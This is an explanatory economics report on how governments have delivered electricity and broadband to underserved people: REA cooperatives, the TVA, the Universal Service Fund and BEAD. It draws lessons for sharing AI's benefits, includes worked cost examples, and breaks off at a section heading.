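# Public delivery of general-purpose technologies and its lessons for sharing the benefits of AI

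## Why markets leave people out, and what public delivery means

Public delivery is the use of government money, ownership or law to bring a good or service to people whom private sellers serve late or not at all. Governments have used it for electricity, vaccines, broadband and medical care, and some have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies often come first. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York, the first commercial central power station in the United States, opened in September 1882. By 1940, 78.7 percent of occupied American homes had electric light, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, some of them reached with the help of federal loans for rural lines. Worldwide, 655 million people still live without electricity, according to the World Bank's *Accelerating universal energy access* (2026). Whether any of these earlier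 arrangements could spread the benefits of advanced AI depends on why people went without and which of those causes each arrangement removed.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) defined such technologies by three traits. They spread to most sectors of the economy. They improve over time and so, in Jovanovic and Rousseau's restatement of the criteria, keep lowering costs. They also prompt further inventions by making research more productive in the industries that use them. Electric motors, for instance, cut factories' energy bills and also let engineers design better factories.

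Electricity and broadband, the fast connection that carries the internet, are both general-purpose technologies. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists electricity and the internet. A vaccine is not one, since it has a single purpose, and neither is a national health system, which is an institution rather than a technology. They belong in the comparison because each reached whole populations, which is the achievement at issue. The label needs some care. David and Wright (1999) read a list that ran from the waterwheel to lasers and the factory system, and worried in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the concept "may be getting out of hand."

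*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) finds "suggestive evidence" that generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has all three features. The OECD reached a similar judgement. Improvement is the easiest to document. A $349 graphics chip delivered 0.3 teraflops (trillions of calculations a second) in 2007, and a $299 chip delivered 15.1 in 2024, so the price of a unit of processing power fell almost sixtyfold. Breadth is harder to measure. A Census Bureau survey representing American firms of all sizes found that roughly 17 percent used AI in March 2026, while a McKinsey survey that included many large corporations had reported 88 percent a few months earlier. Baily and colleagues attribute most of that gap to differences between large and small firms.

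General-purpose technologies can take decades to pay off. In the standard account, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) compared the slow start of computers with that of electricity. In 1899, seventeen years after the Pearl Street power station opened, electric light reached 3 percent of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery.

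The reason was largely the design of factory buildings. A steam-powered factory had a central engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines, and owners stacked the floors to keep the shafts short. Many owners who bought electric motors attached them to sections of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive, and gained little. The large savings came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without shafts to hold up, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and a fault in one department no longer stopped the rest. But this layout required a new factory, and few owners would scrap a plant that still ran. David and Wright date the real momentum of electrification to the years after 1914–1917, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. Electricity's share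 of factory power then rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

Productivity then grew much faster. American manufacturers had raised output relative to the capital and labour they used by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 they raised it by more than 5 percent a year. Electricity was only part of the cause. David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors, and the end of mass immigration from Europe had also pushed up wages and changed how firms hired and organised workers. Evidence from individual factories supports a causal role for electricity. In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) followed manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and found that those who electrified raised productivity and output relative to those who did not. The effects on their workers were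 mixed. An evaluation of a public programme after three or four years could therefore miss a large gain, and some people could still fail to benefit from that gain.

### Four reasons

A power line costs nearly the same to build whether ten households use it or a hundred. Once the poles are up, another connection needs little more than a cable to the house. Such costs produce a natural monopoly, a service that one supplier can provide more cheaply than several, since a competitor would have to put up a second row of poles. They also create a pricing problem, described by Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*. To connect every household that values a connection at more than the cost of adding it, the company must charge only that added cost, but then it never recovers the cost of the poles. Kenya's national utility faced this problem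 in 2013, when it charged $398 for a rural connection and estimated its own cost at $1,435. After the government refused to let the price rise to $796, the utility announced that it would connect only homes a single cable away from a line. It resumed wider service after the state agreed to cover the excess cost for a time.

Some of the benefit may also go to people other than the buyer. Vaccination protects people the vaccinated person would otherwise have infected, who pay nothing towards it. In rural Kenya, people charge their phones, watch television or sit in better light at the homes of neighbours who have electricity. Knowledge can also benefit others. Engineers who worked out how to lay out an electric factory could not keep the method from their competitors, so they earned too little from learning it. In David's account, factories therefore electrified more slowly than would have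 been best for society.

Some households also cannot pay. The Kenyan connection cost $398, while most rural households had a yearly income of less than $1,000 a person. The World Bank and its partners report that many households cannot afford the connection fee, the wiring or basic service even where the infrastructure is in place. Lack of credit is a barrier as well as poverty. A family may expect to gain more than $398 over the years but be unable to raise the sum at once, in which case a loan would be enough.

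Finally, people who have never lived with a technology have to guess what it is worth, and may guess too low. Lee and colleagues list lack of information about long-run benefits as one reason demand can understate value, and add that parents may give their children's future earnings less weight than a government would. This argument is the easiest to abuse, because an official can explain away any refusal as ignorance. In Lee and colleagues' experiment in Kenya, households wanted connections far less than policymakers had expected, and the policymakers may have been the ones who misjudged.

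These causes need different remedies, several of which leave the market in place. Cash helps the poor and lets them buy something else if they prefer. Credit helps people who could pay over time, and a free trial helps those who do not know how useful the technology would be to them. The case for subsidising the technology itself is clearest when fixed costs are high or when its use benefits others.

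### A village of 100 households

Suppose a village without electricity has 100 households, and the most they would pay for a connection ranges evenly from $0 to $400. A line to the village costs $10,000, plus $100 for each household connected. At a price of *p* dollars, 100 − *p*/4 households buy, so a private firm makes (*p* − 100) × (100 − *p*/4) before paying for the line. The firm makes the most at a price of $250, when on average 37.5 households buy and it earns $150 on each, for a total of $5,625. This is less than the $10,000 cost of the line, so the firm does not build it, and nobody in the village gets electricity.

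If the government pays for the line and sets the price at $100, the cost of one more connection, 75 households connect. Of these, the household that values the connection most would have paid $400 and so gains $300, while the one that values it least breaks even. The average gain is $150, for a total of $11,250. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the most that users would have paid minus what they do pay. The line costs $10,000, so the subsidy is worth paying. If the line ran over harder ground and cost $15,000, the households would still gain only $11,250, and the subsidy would waste $3,750.

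| Price of a connection | Households connected | Consumer surplus | Firm's margin before the line | Net gain, $10,000 line | Net gain, $15,000 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 37.5 | $2,812.50 | $5,625 | −$1,562.50 | −$6,562.50 |
| $100 | 75 | $11,250 | $0 | $1,250 | −$3,750 |
| Free | 100 | $20,000 | −$10,000 | $0 | −$5,000 |

Giving connections away to all 100 households uses up the whole gain, even with the cheaper line, because the last 25 households value a connection at $50 on average and each connection costs $100. Universal service is a policy that everyone in a territory can get a service at an affordable price, with others paying for the unprofitable customers. It therefore often needs a further justification, which benefits to neighbours can provide. If each connection is worth an extra $60 to other people, even the $15,000 line is worth building. The best price falls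 to $40, 90 households connect, and the net gain is $1,200. Lee and colleagues draw the same three situations as curves, showing a subsidy that produces a net gain, one that doesn't because fixed costs are higher, and one that does again once spillovers are counted.

Fairness can also justify public delivery, because willingness to pay depends partly on wealth. A household that would pay $50 for light may need it as badly as one that would pay $400. In the sums above, a dollar of gain counts the same whoever receives it. A government that gives more weight to gains for the poor will accept some projects that fail this test.

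In this example, a market might also provide power without public money. A firm that could charge each household exactly what it was willing to pay would collect $11,250 above the cost of the connections and would build the line unaided, though the households would keep none of the surplus. If better equipment brought the cost of the line below $5,625, the firm would build it even at a single price, and 37 or 38 households would have power without any subsidy. General-purpose technologies do get cheaper, so waiting is a real alternative to public spending. The $1,250 gain from building the line publicly would also disappear if collecting each dollar of tax cost the economy more than 12.5 cents in lost activity.

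### Access, use and benefit

A household that buys a connection may not use it or gain what it expected, although the argument so far assumes it will do both. Access, use and benefit are therefore separate. Access means being able to get a technology at an affordable price. Use means taking it up and continuing with it. Benefit is the measurable improvement in income, health, learning or time that follows from use.

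Many more people have internet coverage than use the internet. About 97 percent of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, but 76 percent use the internet, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. In high-income countries 93 percent use it, and in low-income countries 32 percent. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025 Overview Report* (2025), from the mobile operators' industry body, the GSMA, reports that 4 percent of people have no mobile broadband coverage, while 38 percent have coverage but do not use it. In Africa, nearly 1 billion people have coverage but do not use it, according to GSMA figures in WeeTracker's *Mobile Coverage Reaches 91% Of Africans Yet 1 Billion Remain Offline* (2026).

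However, people can have coverage without access if they cannot afford a data plan. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1 percent of average income, against a widely recognised affordability target of 2 percent. The 38 percent includes both people who live within coverage but cannot afford a plan and people who could afford one but see no point in it. A subsidy would help only the first group.

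The benefits of use are even harder to establish. The GSMA, an industry group, projects that getting everyone who lives within coverage online would have added $3.5 trillion to world output between 2023 and 2030. Such projections can be wrong. In rural Kenya, newly connected households showed no meaningful gains after 16 and 32 months.

### Delivery models

A government that decides to act has to settle who pays for the technology, who owns it, who runs it and who is entitled to it. The answers make up a delivery model, and they are largely independent of one another. Taxpayers can pay for a network that a private company owns, and a city can own a network and hire a company to run it. Every resident can be entitled to the technology, or only people below a certain income, or only those who pay a fee.

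Who pays for a service also affects how hard its provider works to win users. *Expanding Access to Public AI Models* (Jackson, 2024) argues that revenue for public AI services should depend on usage, as it did for the BBC, whose licence-fee income gave it a reason to get more radios into homes and keep its audiences large. But a provider funded by fees has less reason to seek out people who cannot pay them, which is why some funding models rely on taxes instead.

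Governments have tried five main approaches. From the 1930s, the US federal government made low-interest loans to customer-owned electric utilities in rural areas. For broadband, governments have mostly paid private companies to build where revenue from customers would not cover the cost. Some cities and districts have built networks that the local government or its utility owns. For vaccines, a government or an international body buys doses in bulk and gives them out free. In a national health system, the law entitles every resident to tax-funded care, so the state must also decide which treatments are worth their price.

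## Rural electrification in the United States: public loans to customer-owned utilities

In 1925, 3.2 percent of American farms had electricity. The share reached 10 percent in 1930 and passed 90 percent by 1950, according to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback 2013). Much of this growth followed the 1935 founding of the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), a federal agency that made low-interest loans for rural power lines. Most of the money went to cooperatives, which were nonprofit companies owned by their customers.

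Private companies had stayed out of rural areas mainly because customers there lived far apart. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) quotes a 1925 trade magazine as saying that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in rural areas. In 1923 the industry's trade association supervised the building of twelve rural lines for 359 families, an experiment that lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000 (Lewis and Severnini, 2017). Companies that did extend their lines usually asked farmers to pay for construction, at $2,000 to $3,000 a mile, and then charged them more for power than customers in town, according to *Rural Lines—USA* (1981), the Rural Electrification Administration's (REA) own history. An REA economist wrote in 1940 that most of the farms these companies served lay along main highways near cities or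 used a lot of power (quoted by the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, NRECA).

### From a county map to a power line

An application began with a public meeting and a county map. Local organisers marked the farms that wanted electricity, drew a route past as many of them as possible and collected a $5 membership fee from each. The REA was likely to approve a line if the organisers could sign up three members per mile. Five dollars was a lot of money in the Depression, and one organiser in South Carolina sometimes took $2 in cash and a note for the other $3. In Meeker County, Minnesota, though, nearly 700 farmers joined within 27 days, according to MinnPost's *Power to the farmer*.

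The group then incorporated under state law, hired a lawyer and an engineer, and sent the REA its drawings and a map that the agency could check. It also had to find a supplier of wholesale power, since most cooperatives bought their electricity from existing companies and only distributed it. Many applications depended on this supply contract, because power made up about 75 percent of borrowers' total payments and the REA turned down projects whose wholesale price was too high for them to repay the loan. The agency looked for a price of about one cent per kilowatt-hour, the energy that ten 100-watt bulbs use in an hour. If no company would sell at a workable price, it could lend the cooperative the money for its own generators. Generating plants took only about 3.7 percent of the REA's early lending, but Econ Focus' *Electrifying Rural America* (2020) credits the threat of such loans with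 bringing prices down.

The loan ran for 25 years. Its interest rate followed the government's long-term borrowing cost and ranged from 2.69 to 3 percent, when most loans of this type charged 6 percent. The cooperative repaid it out of members' electricity bills. The electrical equipment was the collateral, so a farmer whose cooperative failed stood to lose the $5 fee but not the farm. Members also had to let the line cross their land without payment, and by 1941 cooperatives had collected more than a million signed permissions for this.

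A typical project borrowed $230,000, or $920 a mile and $287.50 a customer, to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers, three-quarters of them farms. Repaying the loan in equal yearly amounts over 25 years would cost each customer about $16.50 a year at 3 percent interest and $22.50 at 6 percent, so cheap credit saved each customer about $6 a year. Cheaper construction saved more, since at $2,000 a mile, a common estimate before the REA, the same network would have cost each customer about $36 a year even at 3 percent.

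| Cost of a mile of line | Cost per customer | Yearly repayment at 3 percent | Yearly repayment at 6 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $920 (typical REA project) | $287.50 | $16.51 | $22.49 |
| $1,356 (private companies' estimate, 1935) | $423.75 | $24.34 | $33.15 |
| $2,000 (common estimate before the REA) | $625.00 | $35.89 | $48.89 |

These sums cover only the lines. Each household also paid for its power, its wiring and whatever it plugged in.

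### Why cooperatives took the money

The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) did not set out to create cooperatives. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it by executive order in May 1935 as part of an unemployment relief programme, with $100 million to spend. Its first head, the engineer Morris Cooke, insisted on lending the money rather than giving it away. He expected power companies to do 90 percent of the work because he thought it was too complicated for rural people, according to NRECA's *Bias Against Rural America Hampered Electrification*.

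That summer a committee of private utilities offered to take the whole $100 million. It proposed to build lines at $1,356 a mile, while Cooke had earlier projected costs as low as $300 (NRECA, *The IOUs Showed Their Cards Early*). The committee also told him that very few farms needing electricity for major farm work lacked it, at a time when 89 percent of farms had no service from a power station. Cooke turned the proposal down. Most companies then did not apply, because they expected to lose money at the rates the REA required and did not want the federal government to control their prices. Cooke next tried city-owned utilities, but laws limited how far many of them could run lines beyond the city boundary (Asterisk, *How Co-ops Electrified America*, 2025). Cooperatives eventually received 90 percent of the funds, and in 1936 Congress passed a law that gave nonprofit and public bodies preference.

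Each customer of an electric cooperative is a member with one vote, whatever the size of their bill. The members elect the board, and there are no outside shareholders. When a cooperative takes in more than it spends, it credits the surplus to its members in proportion to what each paid for power. A member who accounts for one-thousandth of the year's sales would get a $10 credit from a $10,000 surplus. Cooperatives usually keep the surplus for some years to repair lines and pay down debt, then return it in cash, often starting with the oldest credits.

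Customer ownership lowers the price on lines that can pay for themselves, but it does little to change which lines are worth building. In the village of 100 households described earlier, no single price could recover the cost of a $10,000 line, so a cooperative would have failed there just as a private firm would. If better design cut the cost to $5,000, a private firm would build the line, charge $250 and connect 37 or 38 households. A cooperative needs only to break even, so it could charge $200 and connect 50.

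### Engineers, lawyers and a travelling show

Much of the REA's help was expertise. Few states had laws that clearly allowed electric cooperatives, so in 1937 its lawyers wrote a model law, which 23 states had adopted by 1940. The law exempted cooperatives from state utility regulators, on the reasoning that customers who own the company can regulate it themselves. The agency also trained managers and bookkeepers, whose appointment by a cooperative required its approval, and monitored each borrower's accounts.

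Engineers at the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) cut the cost of a mile of line from about $2,000 to $850. They used stronger wire that could span longer gaps, which reduced the number of poles per mile from about 30 to 18. They also left crossarms off simpler lines and standardised the equipment. Separate crews followed one another along the road to mark sites, dig holes, set poles and string wire, and a contractor could finish three miles on a good day. A record sleet storm in eastern Iowa in the winter of 1938 tested the durability of these lighter lines. It brought down more than 5,000 telephone poles and broke telephone wires in over 200,000 places. On the REA-financed lines, wires broke in 200 places and one pole snapped, although 17 miles of poles fell over intact.

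Cooperatives also needed their members to use plenty of power, because a line cost the same however little they used. Many farmers had planned to use electricity only for a few light bulbs. The REA made five-year loans for wiring and organised group contracts that cut the price of wiring a farm from about $70 to $55. From 1937 its customers could also buy appliances on credit through the Electric Home and Farm Authority, a federal lender that had begun in the Tennessee Valley (Free 2017, *Meet Mr. Kilowatt*). Buyers typically paid 15 percent down and the rest over 30 months. The Authority also pressed manufacturers for plainer, cheaper models and claimed to have halved the price of one electric stove.

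Staff of the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) demonstrated equipment farm by farm, and a travelling show called the "REA Circus" displayed milking machines and motors and gave cooking lessons in tents set up in pastures. More than 400,000 people had attended the show by the end of 1940. In one area the agency surveyed after a year of this work, 84 percent of farm customers owned an electric iron and a radio, and 63 percent had a washing machine. The REA chose which results to publish, so ownership in this area may have been unusually high. Econ Focus reports that Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, who found little demand for electricity connections in an experiment in Kenya, judged in 2020 that credit was crucial to the American programme's success.

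### Effects on farms and land

By 1940 borrowers had built over 250,000 miles of line and connected more than 956,000 farms. Kitchens and Fishback studied the effect on rural economies in 1,377 counties that had fewer than 20,000 people in 1930. They tested whether counties improved more over the following decade where the REA had lent more per farm. Comparing each county with its own past removes lasting differences between counties, such as soil quality. They also adjusted for each county's starting conditions, other federal spending under the New Deal, and distance to the nearest power station and transmission line, because the REA favoured places near the grid.

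To check whether counties that organised a cooperative were already growing faster than others, Kitchens and Fishback ran a placebo test, repeating their comparison on the 1920s, before the REA existed. Loans made after 1935 can't have caused growth in the 1920s, so any link would have meant that the counties differed in some way the comparison had missed. With all their adjustments in place, they found no significant link in the outcomes they could test.

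The average loan in borrowing counties was $77 a farm, in 1967 dollars. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that it raised the value of output per farm by about 5 percent. During the Depression, the loans mostly limited losses. The value of farmland and buildings fell by about 16.5 percent an acre over the decade, and would have fallen by about 20 percent without the loans. The loans also account for about 13 percent of the decline in infant mortality in those counties. Kitchens and Fishback found little effect outside farming. Retail sales per person were about 3 percent higher, but retail workers earned less, and population did not clearly change.

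A weakness of the study is that distance from the grid, which Kitchens and Fishback treat as the main reason some counties got more money, explains only 3.3 percent of the variation in loans per farm. Other factors, perhaps including the energy of local organisers, must explain the rest, and communities with energetic organisers might also have recovered faster from the Depression. A test on the prosperous 1920s can't fully rule out that possibility.

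The cost to taxpayers is clearer. Kitchens and Fishback value the interest subsidy at 18 to 26 percent of the loan, compared with the 5 to 6 percent interest that private lenders would have charged. Private rates included a premium for the risk of default, but very few borrowers defaulted. At the end of 1942, 3 percent were behind on interest and 0.7 percent on principal, while more than half the loans were ahead of schedule. Careful screening and the wartime boom in farm incomes both helped. Because the government also charged borrowers roughly what it paid to borrow, it lost little on the lending. The subsidy estimate leaves out the cost of the government's lawyers, engineers and trainers, a staff that grew from 99 in 1935 to 788 in 1939.

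Lewis and Severnini studied a longer period and the whole power grid, including private lines. They followed 2,162 rural counties as new power stations opened between 1930 and 1960. Companies built large stations near fuel, cooling water and city customers, and rural buyers could use less than 10 percent of the output, so some farms gained easier access to electricity for reasons that had little to do with farming. Farmland and house values rose in those places, while local wages barely changed. They calculate from the rise in land values that a typical farm household would have given up 24 percent of its yearly income for electricity, or $2,400 in 1990 dollars. With three farms per mile, that would cover the cost of building the line, about $7,200 per mile in the same dollars, within a year.

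Lewis and Severnini attribute 60 percent of the gain to better homes and the rest to more productive farming. Pumped water and washing machines spared families many hours of hard work without raising anyone's wages, so a study of incomes alone would miss most of the benefit. The 24 percent estimate is rough. A power station ten miles closer raised farmland values by just under 0.5 percent and the share of farms with electricity by about a third of a percentage point. Lewis and Severnini scaled these small effects up to full electrification, and an earlier draft of their paper gave 41 percent.

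By 2000, counties that had gained access to electricity early had 15 percent more people than similar counties that gained it late. Many of the early counties near cities had become suburbs. Some of this growth may have shifted from other counties, in which case the country gained less than the comparison suggests.

### Would the lines have come anyway?

The REA lent first where repayment looked safest, which meant places near the existing grid with enough willing neighbours. Farmers elsewhere had to wait. One Georgia farmer who offered his $5 learned that his house was too far from the line and an extension would cost him $165, so he moved the house for $50. Most people in his position couldn't do that, and the first systems left out many farmers who wanted power, according to the REA's own history.

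Private companies made the gaps worse. In most states a cooperative could not operate where a company already supplied power, so companies built "spite lines" to the better-off farms, sometimes almost overnight, and left the cooperative with the sparser territory around them. Company representatives also came to organising meetings and suggested that members could be liable for the whole loan. Kitchens and Fishback report that such fears delayed some cooperatives and stopped others from forming.

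*Powering American Farms* (Hirsh 2022) argues that power companies laid much of the groundwork for rural electrification before 1935 by studying farm uses of electricity with universities and farmers' associations. Private firms wired more farms than the REA did until 1950, according to the bookseller Woodslane's description of the book. If so, the usual story gives the agency too much credit. Casey Cater, reviewing the book for the *Indiana Magazine of History*, accepts much of the argument but objects that Hirsh often takes the companies at their word. Hirsh also shows that the companies spent very little on rural electrification before 1935, and that the threat of publicly owned power pushed them to spend even that much.

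The count of private connections also can't show what would have happened without the REA, because the agency changed what private companies did. Before 1935 a company could put off serving the countryside and expect the territory to be unclaimed later. Once a cooperative could take that territory, waiting became risky, and companies built rural lines faster. They could also see that a mile of line could be built for less than $2,000. Most farms near towns would probably have got power eventually, as costs fell and farm incomes recovered. The strongest case for the REA is that it brought power some years sooner, and if Lewis and Severnini are even roughly right, each of those years was worth a good deal to a farm family.

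### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The federal government also tried public ownership. President Calvin Coolidge blocked a bill for a public power plant at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, in 1928, and President Herbert Hoover vetoed another in 1931. But in 1933 Congress chartered the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that took over the site, built more dams and sold the electricity. By 1952 it supplied 175 counties in seven states, mostly through city-owned utilities and cooperatives that ran the local lines. The TVA gave cooperatives a public source of wholesale power, but it required far more capital than poles and wire. The effects of its electricity are also harder to isolate, because the dams controlled floods and their construction brought roads and jobs. Kitchens and Fishback conclude that, where there is a choice, extending lines from existing power stations is much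 cheaper than building dams.

### What the model depended on

Electric cooperatives needed long-term credit to spread. In 1914 farmers in Yellow Medicine County, Minnesota, set up one of the country's first, and each farm paid $400 to $750 for its share of the equipment. Seven years later it served 50 farms. Farmers in North Carolina explored the same idea before 1935 but could not raise the money. The country had only 33 electric cooperatives in 1930. Once the REA offered long-term credit, the number rose to several hundred within five years.

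Lending worked as well as it did because farmers already had experience running cooperatives. In 1935 there were about 10,700 farm cooperatives of all kinds, with more than three million members, so the REA had to explain electricity but not joint ownership of a business. It still had to overcome bad memories of the 1920s, when many dairy and other cooperatives failed. A lender that only sent money to new groups with no engineer or bookkeeper would probably have lost much more of it.

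The model also relied on electricity that others already produced. A cooperative of 800 members could own poles and wires, but in most cases it could not have built an efficient power station. It had little bargaining power over the company that owned one, though the REA's willingness to finance a rival plant gave it some.

Finally, customers had to be able to cover the cost, even with a loan to spread it over time. Families who were too poor or lived too far apart could not do so on the original terms. In 1944 Congress cut the interest rate to 2 percent and allowed 35 years for repayment. A customer's payments of $16.50 a year, which had repaid $287.50, could now repay about $412. At $920 a mile, a line now needed 2.2 customers per mile to be affordable, down from 3.2.

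## Broadband: subsidised companies and publicly owned networks

Rural internet lines, like rural power lines, cost a lot per customer because each mile of line serves few people. The US government has mainly paid private companies to build them, rather than lending to cooperatives as it did for electricity. Chattanooga, Stockholm and Australia built publicly owned networks instead. Both models have produced wide coverage at a reasonable cost in some places and expensive failures in others.

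### Charging telephone customers

For much of the twentieth century, the Bell telephone monopoly paid for rural service by charging some customers more than their service cost so that others could pay less, a practice called cross-subsidy. Competition makes this hard to sustain. Suppose a company serves 900 customers in a town at a cost of $20 each and 100 on farms at $70 each. A uniform price of $25 covers the total cost of $25,000. But a rival that serves only the town can charge $22, and once the town customers leave, nobody pays the extra cost of the farms. If the government instead collects $5 from every customer, whichever company serves them, it can pay the farms' supplier $50 a line. Everyone again pays $25, including the $5 charge, and the rival can't attract customers by avoiding that charge.

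Congress took the second approach in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which led to the Universal Service Fund. To finance the fund, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, charges telecoms companies a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international services. Companies may pass the charge on to customers as a line on their bills.

The FCC resets the percentage every three months. According to its *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026), the fund needed $2.003 billion for July to September, and companies expected to collect $7.222 billion. The FCC subtracted the fund's needs from the companies' expected revenue, so that the charge would not apply to its own proceeds, then took 1 percent off the remainder for unpaid bills. Dividing $2.003 billion by the resulting $5.167 billion gave a rate of 38.8 percent, so a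 customer with $10 of interstate charges could pay another $3.88.

The rate for the last quarter of 2026 is 42.0 percent, according to *Announcements* (2026) from USAC, the private non-profit company that runs the fund for the FCC. The rate has risen over the years mainly because the charge falls mostly on voice services, while broadband subscriptions are exempt. Revenue subject to the charge has fallen by more than 47 percent since late 2015. It was $7.60 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to TLP's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q1 Contribution Factor* (2025), and $7.22 billion two quarters later. If it fell another 10 percent and spending stayed the same, a 38.8 percent rate would rise to 45 percent. Yet the fund, at roughly $8 billion a year, now supports broadband much more than voice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at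 37.6% in 2026* (2025). People with only a telephone therefore help to pay for other people's internet lines, whatever their income.

About 53 percent of the programme spending planned for the third quarter of 2026 was for companies serving rural areas where costs are high. Another 26 percent was for schools and libraries, which get discounts of 20 to 90 percent on internet service, with the largest going to schools in poor areas. Lifeline, which takes $9.25 a month off poor households' phone or internet bills, made up 13 percent. Rural clinics and hospitals also get help with their connections.

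The fund nearly lost its legal basis. Consumers' Research, a conservative non-profit group, argued that the charge was a tax, that Congress had left its size to the FCC, and that the FCC had handed the decision to a private company, USAC. A federal appeals court agreed in 2024, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by 6 votes to 3 in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "no impermissible transfer of authority has occurred" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund*, 2025). The majority held that the 1996 law limits the FCC to raising what is sufficient for the purposes it lists, and that USAC only advises and calculates. The ruling preserved the fund but did not address its shrinking revenue. Broadband providers and the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, want large technology companies to contribute.

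### A subsidy that ran out

In 2021 Congress created a much larger subsidy for poor households, the Affordable Connectivity Program. It took up to $30 a month off a household's internet bill, or up to $75 on tribal lands. Households qualified if their income was no more than twice the federal poverty line or if they already received certain other benefits. Each household chose a plan, and the government paid the discount to the internet company. About 23 million households, roughly one in six in the country, had enrolled by early 2024.

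At $30 a month for each enrolled household, the subsidy cost $8.3 billion a year, about as much as the whole Universal Service Fund. Congress had provided a one-time sum of $14.2 billion and did not approve more. The FCC stopped enrolling households in February 2024, and the programme ended on 1 June. Lifeline, a much smaller programme funded by a dedicated charge, continued.

People disagree about how many households the programme brought online. In an FCC survey, 68 percent of participants said they had previously had inconsistent internet service or none. Republican senators, including John Thune and Ted Cruz, objected that most of the money went to people who already paid for broadband. Both claims could be partly right, because a household that drops its service whenever money is short is an existing customer in some months and unconnected in others. The cable company Charter had about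 five million customers in the programme. It lost 149,000 internet customers in the quarter when the programme ended, and blamed mainly the end of the subsidy. That loss is small compared with five million, which suggests that most households kept paying, at least at first, though Charter also offered them deals to stay.

### BEAD: $42.45 billion for the last unserved places

The same 2021 law set aside $42.45 billion for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states money to pay companies to build networks. Each state lists the homes and businesses without adequate service, companies bid for the subsidy they would need to reach them, and the state picks the winners. The programme counts "locations," meaning buildings where a company could install service, so a block of flats counts once.

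The original rules favoured fibre-optic cable, which costs a lot to lay but lasts for decades. In June 2025 the Trump administration put wireless and satellite services on a more equal footing with fibre, and made states run the bidding again and choose the cheapest adequate bid. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the agency in charge, credits the changes with savings of $21 billion. Some of the reduction in cost came from changing which locations were eligible. According to the Quello Center's *Indicators and Methods for the Assessment of BEAD Implementation* (2026), the number of eligible locations fell in most states, partly because private companies and other programmes had reached them, and partly because the new rules counted places with a type of wireless service that uses unlicensed airwaves as already served.

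By August 2026 the government had approved all 56 plans from states and territories. The plans would spend $18.19 billion to serve 3.79 million locations, 63 percent of them by fibre and 22 percent by satellite, according to Neenan (2026), in *With all BEAD Plans Approved*. That is about $4,800 of public money per location, before the companies' own contributions, but the amount varies widely. North Dakota is spending $6.1 million on 279 locations, about $21,900 each, according to Broadband Breakfast's *North Dakota Signs All BEAD Contracts* (2026), and nearly all of them will get fibre. Satellite connections look much cheaper when only grants are compared, because they need no trench, but the satellites last only about five years and their users share limited capacity.

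Very few people had a BEAD connection by late 2026. The first, from a Nebraska company, went live in May, four and a half years after the law passed. The company had upgraded three radios that could serve 93 homes and businesses (Broadband Breakfast, *Nebraska's Vistabeam Turns on BEAD Connection*, 2026). Some households in Bossier Parish, Louisiana, were also among the first connected, StateScoop reported. By September, Michigan, Hawaii, Virginia and California were among the states building (Clark, *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next*, 2026). Louisiana, the first state to get final approval, expected to finish nearly 15,000 locations by early 2027 (WBRZ, *ConnectLA says it will finish construction on nearly 15,000 broadband serviceable locations*, 2026). This would be 0.4 percent of the national plan. About 93 percent of Louisiana has high-speed service, up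 from 83 percent two years earlier (Paterson, *Jeff Landry's broadband victory lap skips over who wrote the check*, 2026), but most of that gain must have come from earlier grants and private building.

Delay has also raised the price of building. *In Maryland and Minnesota, a Cheaper BEAD is Costing More* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Maryland's broadband director said in November 2026 that construction costs had risen 40 percent since the rule change, and 70 percent in some cases. A company that won with a low bid may now lose money by building, and some winners are giving up their awards, according to *Broadband Shorts September 2026* (2026), on the consultant's blog POTs and PANs. The economist Oliver Williamson described this weakness of bidding in 1976, after studying a cable television franchise in Oakland, California. The winner there had promised a low price, then asked for easier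 terms once the city depended on it. A brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, applies Williamson's analysis to BEAD and argues that barring states from using the money they saved removed their reason to economise. Louisiana still has about $800 million that it cannot spend on plans such as telehealth and digital training.

The government now plans another round of grants with some of the leftover money. The consulting firm Vernonburg Group estimates that about 900,000 locations would qualify, at an extra cost of $5.3 billion, or $5,900 each, according to Neenan (2026), in *Vernonburg Estimates 900K Remaining BEAD Locations, $5.3 Billion in Extra Deployment Costs*. The networks also have to last, because companies must agree to take no other federal money to build or run service at these locations for at least ten years, as ISE Magazine's *BEAD/BABA Rundown* reports.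 But government auditors found that states had not been told when to check a company's finances after the four-year building period, so an operator could be close to failing without the state knowing.

### Service that was already coming

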